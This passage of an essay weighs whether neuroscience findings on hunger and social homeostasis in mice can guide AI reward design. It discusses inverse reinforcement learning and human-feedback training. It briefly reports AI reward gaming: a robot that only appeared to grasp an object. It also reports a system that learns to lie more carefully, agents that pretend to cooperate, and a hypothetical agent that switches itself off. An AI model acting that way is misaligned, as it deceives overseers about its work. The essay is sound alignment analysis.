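Ten units of food are worth three times as much to the hungrier animal, and food becomes a punishment once the animal is full. A very large meal can be worth nothing. Older models multiply the size of the meal by the level of deprivation, so a meal of 40 units would always be worth four times as much as a meal of 10. Keramati and Gutkin suggest testing this difference in animals.

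When an animal has several needs, the model calculates drive by raising each deviation to the power n, adding the results and taking the m-th root. With n = 4 and m = 2, a single need still gives the squared distance. Suppose the animal is also 20 units short of water. Before it eats, its drive is √(20⁴ + 20⁴) ≈ 566. After food takes its energy from 80 to 90, the drive is √(10⁴ + 20⁴) ≈ 412. The reward from the food is about 153, instead of the 300 it would be without thirst, which fits experiments in which one need suppresses interest in satisfying another.

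A designer who added the squared distances (n = 2 and m = 1) would get the same rewards as before for a hungry animal with no other needs, but thirst would not affect the value of food. Experiments on hunger alone therefore could not show which version to copy.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an agent that maximises this reward keeps its body as close to the set point as it can, provided it discounts the future. If D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at successive steps, the discounted total is

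(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent cannot change D₀, so it can increase the total only by keeping the later drives low. If γ were 1, the intermediate drives would cancel and only the starting and final states would matter. The agent would then have no reason to eat today rather than next week.

The formula also avoids the fault in the amplification program. An agent that lets its energy fall from 100 to 60 gets a reward of −1,600, then 1,600 when it eats enough to return to 100. If γ is 0.9 and the meal comes one step later, the total is −1,600 + 0.9 × 1,600 = −160, so the agent loses reward by going hungry before it eats.

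### Findings that support or strain the formula

Some of the best evidence for the formula comes from animals that act before they have any need. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, researchers presented animals with a distinctive cue each day, then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers presented the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent using the formula learned the same thing, because warming up early made later deviations smaller.

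The theory also has some support from dopamine responses to the taste of salt, which depend on whether the animal needs sodium. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory to these responses.

*Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* (2023) suggests that a fall in hunger drive can cause learning. Researchers activated these neurons with light for 20 minutes of each 30-minute training session, then switched the light off while the mice were still in the same place. When the mice later returned there, well fed and without the light, they ate more than in a different place. Activating the neurons with a drug, without a rapid drop in activity during the session, made mice eat during training but did not produce the later effect, so the learning apparently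 required the activity to fall while the mice were in that place.

However, a fall in actual need cannot be the full explanation. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The researchers then disabled the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water either to the mouth or directly into the stomach. Animals began pecking the yellow key only if it delivered water to the mouth, even though water in the stomach quenches thirst just as well.

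Keramati and Gutkin therefore calculate the reward from an estimate of what the food or water will do to the body, based on taste and other sensations. This explains why animals like saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. It also weakens their guarantee, because an agent that maximises estimated drive reduction will look after its body only if the estimates are right on average.

They had to change the formula again to account for overeating, by adding a bonus T for very tasty food. Suppose T is 21 for each unit of food. If an agent at 110 eats one more unit, its drive rises from 100 to 121, and the bonus exactly cancels that loss of 21. An agent that considers one unit at a time will stop at about 110 instead of at the setpoint of 100. This reproduces overeating, but the original theory did not predict it, and adding a term for each exception makes a theory harder to refute.

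The activity of the hunger neurons does not match D. It collapses at the sight of food, when the body's energy has not changed, and it rises in the afternoon without making the mouse eat. Keramati and Gutkin present their theory as an account of the algorithm, so it could be right even if no single cell type carries the drive. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) extends the theory with a proposal for how the brain uses the body's state to adjust values it has already learned.

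Simulations offer only limited reassurance about extreme situations. Keramati and Gutkin started 100,000 agents 30 units from the set point and had each take 1,500 one-unit steps. None got more than 61 units away, because an agent that moves at random rarely takes many steps in the same direction before turning back, and it then remembers the punishment. This protection depends on small steps, and a machine that could move 1,000 units at once might do irreversible damage the first time it did so.

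### The need for company

Mice seem to regulate social contact in a similar way to eating. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) housed adult female mice alone for up to five days and then reunited them with their sisters (*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*). The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with the other mouse at the reunion. This rebound stopped growing after five days, and an hour together was enough to satisfy the need.

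The researchers recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, another part of the hypothalamus, and found two groups of cells. Isolation neurons are active while the mouse is alone and fall silent as soon as it has company, and reunion neurons show the opposite pattern.

When the researchers activated isolation neurons in group-housed mice, the mice became more sociable and avoided the chamber where this happened. Silencing the same cells in isolated mice reduced the rebound. Activating reunion neurons also reduced it, and mice preferred the chamber where this happened. But silencing reunion neurons did not increase the rebound, perhaps because the method missed some cells or because mice have other ways of sensing that they have had enough company.

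Liu and colleagues also traced some of the wiring. Reunion neurons connect directly to isolation neurons and mostly release an inhibitory transmitter, so they can probably switch the isolation neurons off. The isolation neurons' outputs seem to have different effects. Activating the branch to the lateral habenula, an area involved in unpleasant experiences, made mice avoid a place but did not make them more sociable. Activating the branch to the arcuate nucleus reduced eating without being unpleasant. A designer who assumed that the unpleasantness of being alone directly produces the search for company might therefore be wrong.

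The most useful result for a designer is the evidence that the circuit measures touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider, but could not touch them, had as strong a rebound as mice that lived alone. Isolated mice preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one, and 30 trips through the cloth tunnel reduced their later rebound. Contact with the cloth inhibited more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons and excited about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons.

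Mice evolved a need for company because living in groups helps them survive, but the circuit estimates company largely from touch, and a piece of cloth can partly satisfy the need. Someone designing a reward who knew only the need's purpose would have picked the wrong variable.

Touch doesn't fully explain the need for company either. Mice that had lacked certain touch-sensitive neurons all their lives showed a smaller rebound than normal. If the need simply grew whenever touch was missing, they should have had a constant, strong need for company. Their smaller rebound suggests that early experience or development affects how the need forms. *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis* (2026) defines social homeostasis as regulating the quality of contact as well as its quantity, and a simple count of touches would leave quality out.

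### Is the algorithm enough?

An engineer could already turn these findings into rough pseudocode (program steps written for people to read):

1. While nothing soft touches the skin, raise the need, up to a limit that it reaches after about five days.
2. While the need is high, give a small negative reward at every moment and make company more attractive.
3. When there is soft touch, give a positive reward and lower the need, so that an hour is enough to satisfy it.

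None of these lines includes a cell type. This is the main argument that function and algorithm are enough, and it follows Marr's view that one algorithm can run on many kinds of hardware.

Byrnes has a similar aim for people. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he looks for readable pseudocode for the innate reactions behind compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness. He divides the brain into a part that learns, which includes the cortex, and a part that follows rules specified by genes, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. His main difficulty is explaining how these innate reactions connect to learned concepts, which he calls the symbol grounding problem.

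His solution relies on what he calls short-term predictors. For fear of spiders, a predictor would work as follows:

1. An innate detector in the brainstem responds to a skittering shape and makes the person jittery.
2. The predictor receives whatever patterns are active in the cortex at that moment, and treats the detector's signal as the right answer.
3. Over time it learns that the patterns for "spider" and "cobweb" go with that signal.
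4. Its own output can then trigger the reaction, so the person becomes jittery on hearing that there is a spider behind them.

Byrnes proposes that a similar process extends an innate signal for "another person is here" to times when one is only thinking about someone. This would allow a person to feel bad about a distant friend's misfortune. He is confident about the predictors but calls his accounts of particular social instincts much more speculative. The abstract of the paper's third version, from May 2026, still describes the result as a sketch of an answer.

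Byrnes thinks plausible pseudocode also needs to fit everyday behaviour and evolution, and to come with an account of how neurons carry it out. If he had to guess, he would place the signal for another person's presence in a small group of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus. Liu and colleagues' reunion neurons are in that area, but they responded much less to an unfamiliar female or a pup than to a reunion. This makes them a poor match, because a general signal for "another mouse is here" should appear in all three cases. To find the right cells, Byrnes suggests starting with an innate face detector and checking each of its targets in turn, which requires knowing the wiring.

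For someone who accepts function and algorithm as enough, the relevant columns of the duration table are "function known" and "algorithm known". Reaching the first took a median of 8 years and the second at least 30.5.

### Why behaviour doesn't settle the reward

The pseudocode for company contains no cell types, but researchers needed experiments on cells to write it. For example, the negative reward in the second line is based on an experiment in which mice avoided a chamber where light activated their isolation neurons. Watching lonely mice seek company would not show whether they were escaping something unpleasant or pursuing something pleasant.

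Computer scientists have studied this problem as inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since no action is then better than any other. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that the problem is harder if the agent may be irrational. The same behaviour could come from an agent that is good at getting what it wants, or from one that wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action. They also showed that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem.

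Keramati and Gutkin's proof is a less extreme example. An agent that maximises the fall in drive also minimises discounted drive. It therefore behaves as if its reward at every moment were the negative of its drive, −D, so nobody could tell the two reward functions apart by observing how it eats.

The two rewards lead to different behavior when the agent gets a new option. Suppose its energy is stuck at 80, no food is coming, and it can switch itself off, which gives it a reward of zero from then on. With the fall in drive as its reward, it already gets zero at every step, so it has no reason to use the switch. With −D, it gets −400 at every step and would switch itself off immediately. A designer who copied the wrong reward might not notice until the agent had access to the switch.

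The ambiguity is a strong argument against inferring a reward function from natural behaviour alone. But the switch example shows that behaviour in a new situation can distinguish two candidate reward functions, so not every ambiguity requires a brain experiment. Brain interventions help when nobody can arrange a suitable situation, or when the rival explanations differ in what the animal feels at a particular moment.

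The wiring map can reveal inputs to a reward signal that nobody thought to test, but it doesn't show whether the signal rewards or punishes, which Liu and colleagues learned by activating the cells. For someone who also requires causal and wiring evidence, the median wait is 24.5 years for the first (the column "causal role shown") and at least 38.5 years for the second ("parts and wiring known").

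*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, published by Patrick Mineault and colleagues in 2024, reviews several ways neuroscience might make AI safer. One is to infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities that learning in the brain reduces (a reward with its sign reversed is one example), from both brain and behavioural data, which is a sensible response to the ambiguity. Another is to train AI systems partly on brain recordings, so that they process information more like people do. This proposal depends mainly on results in the "activity predicted" column, since a model can be useful for it even if nobody knows which reward function produced the activity.

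### Training on human feedback

Many developers don't write a detailed reward function. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A separate program learned to predict their answers, and its predictions became the robot's reward. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip, without anyone having to define a backflip or know anything about the brain. A commenter on Byrnes's post notes that developers of language models also use another model to judge answers against written principles.

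This is a good reason to think that circuit findings add little. People can already judge many things they cannot define. Rich Sutton gave a more general reason in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that methods based on learning and computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in researchers' knowledge. Some researchers now extend this argument to rewards and want machines to learn them.

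The main weakness is that people can reward only what they notice. In the same 2017 work, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. In a more worrying example from Byrnes, a designer intends to punish an AI system for lying but can punish it only when it is caught, so the system may learn to lie more carefully.

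*Reward Function Design* (2025) calls rewards "behaviourist" if they depend only on visible actions and the state of the world, and argues that such rewards will eventually lead capable agents to pretend to cooperate. It suggests that human social rewards are different because they also depend on what a person is thinking. Someone who realises an hour later that a remark was a compliment feels good then, although nothing visible has happened. If this is right, the human brain contains a working example of a kind of reward that human feedback usually doesn't provide.

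His argument would justify studying the circuits, but it doesn't show that designers need them. Engineers can read the internal states of an artificial network directly, and could try basing rewards on them without any biology. Copying a brain's reward wouldn't remove the underlying problem. Saccharin and cloth tunnels falsely trigger the brain's rewards, and people who get social rewards from their own thoughts still lie.

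On present evidence, feedback is more useful than circuit findings for tasks that people can check, and neither the hunger results nor the company results would have helped Christiano's robot. The case for neuroscience is stronger for situations that people can't check, but it depends on an algorithm for human social instincts that nobody has confirmed yet. Relying on feedback alone doesn't require any of the waits listed in the duration table.

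### Using an unfinished finding

A designer can use an incomplete finding if the agent treats the resulting reward function as uncertain. Inverse reward design does this by treating the written reward function as evidence about the intended one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the system can then work out when to trust the written version.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 with a simulated robot whose reward function was written for terrain without lava. When the robot later came across lava, it inferred that the written rewards were unreliable there, and a cautious planner steered around the lava. Suppose a designer gave an agent the mouse's need for company and rewarded soft touch because only companions were soft in the place the designer had in mind. The agent could similarly distrust that reward when it first came across a cloth tunnel.

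Which endpoint a finding must reach depends on what the designer wants to claim about it. If the claim is only that a rule works well in an AI system, a proposed algorithm is enough to start with, because the designer can test the rule in that system. Keramati and Gutkin's formula could help a robot manage its own battery even if no animal uses the formula.

Suppose a designer claims that a rule will make a machine care about people because the same rule makes people care about one another. The designer then needs to know that human brains use that rule. This requires the endpoint "algorithm verified in the parts", at least for the parts that compute the reward. The median time to reach that endpoint in the duration table is at least 38 years, and it may take longer for human social instincts. The human hypothalamus is so small that brain scanners cannot readily show it, as a researcher explains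 in an interview with the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London.
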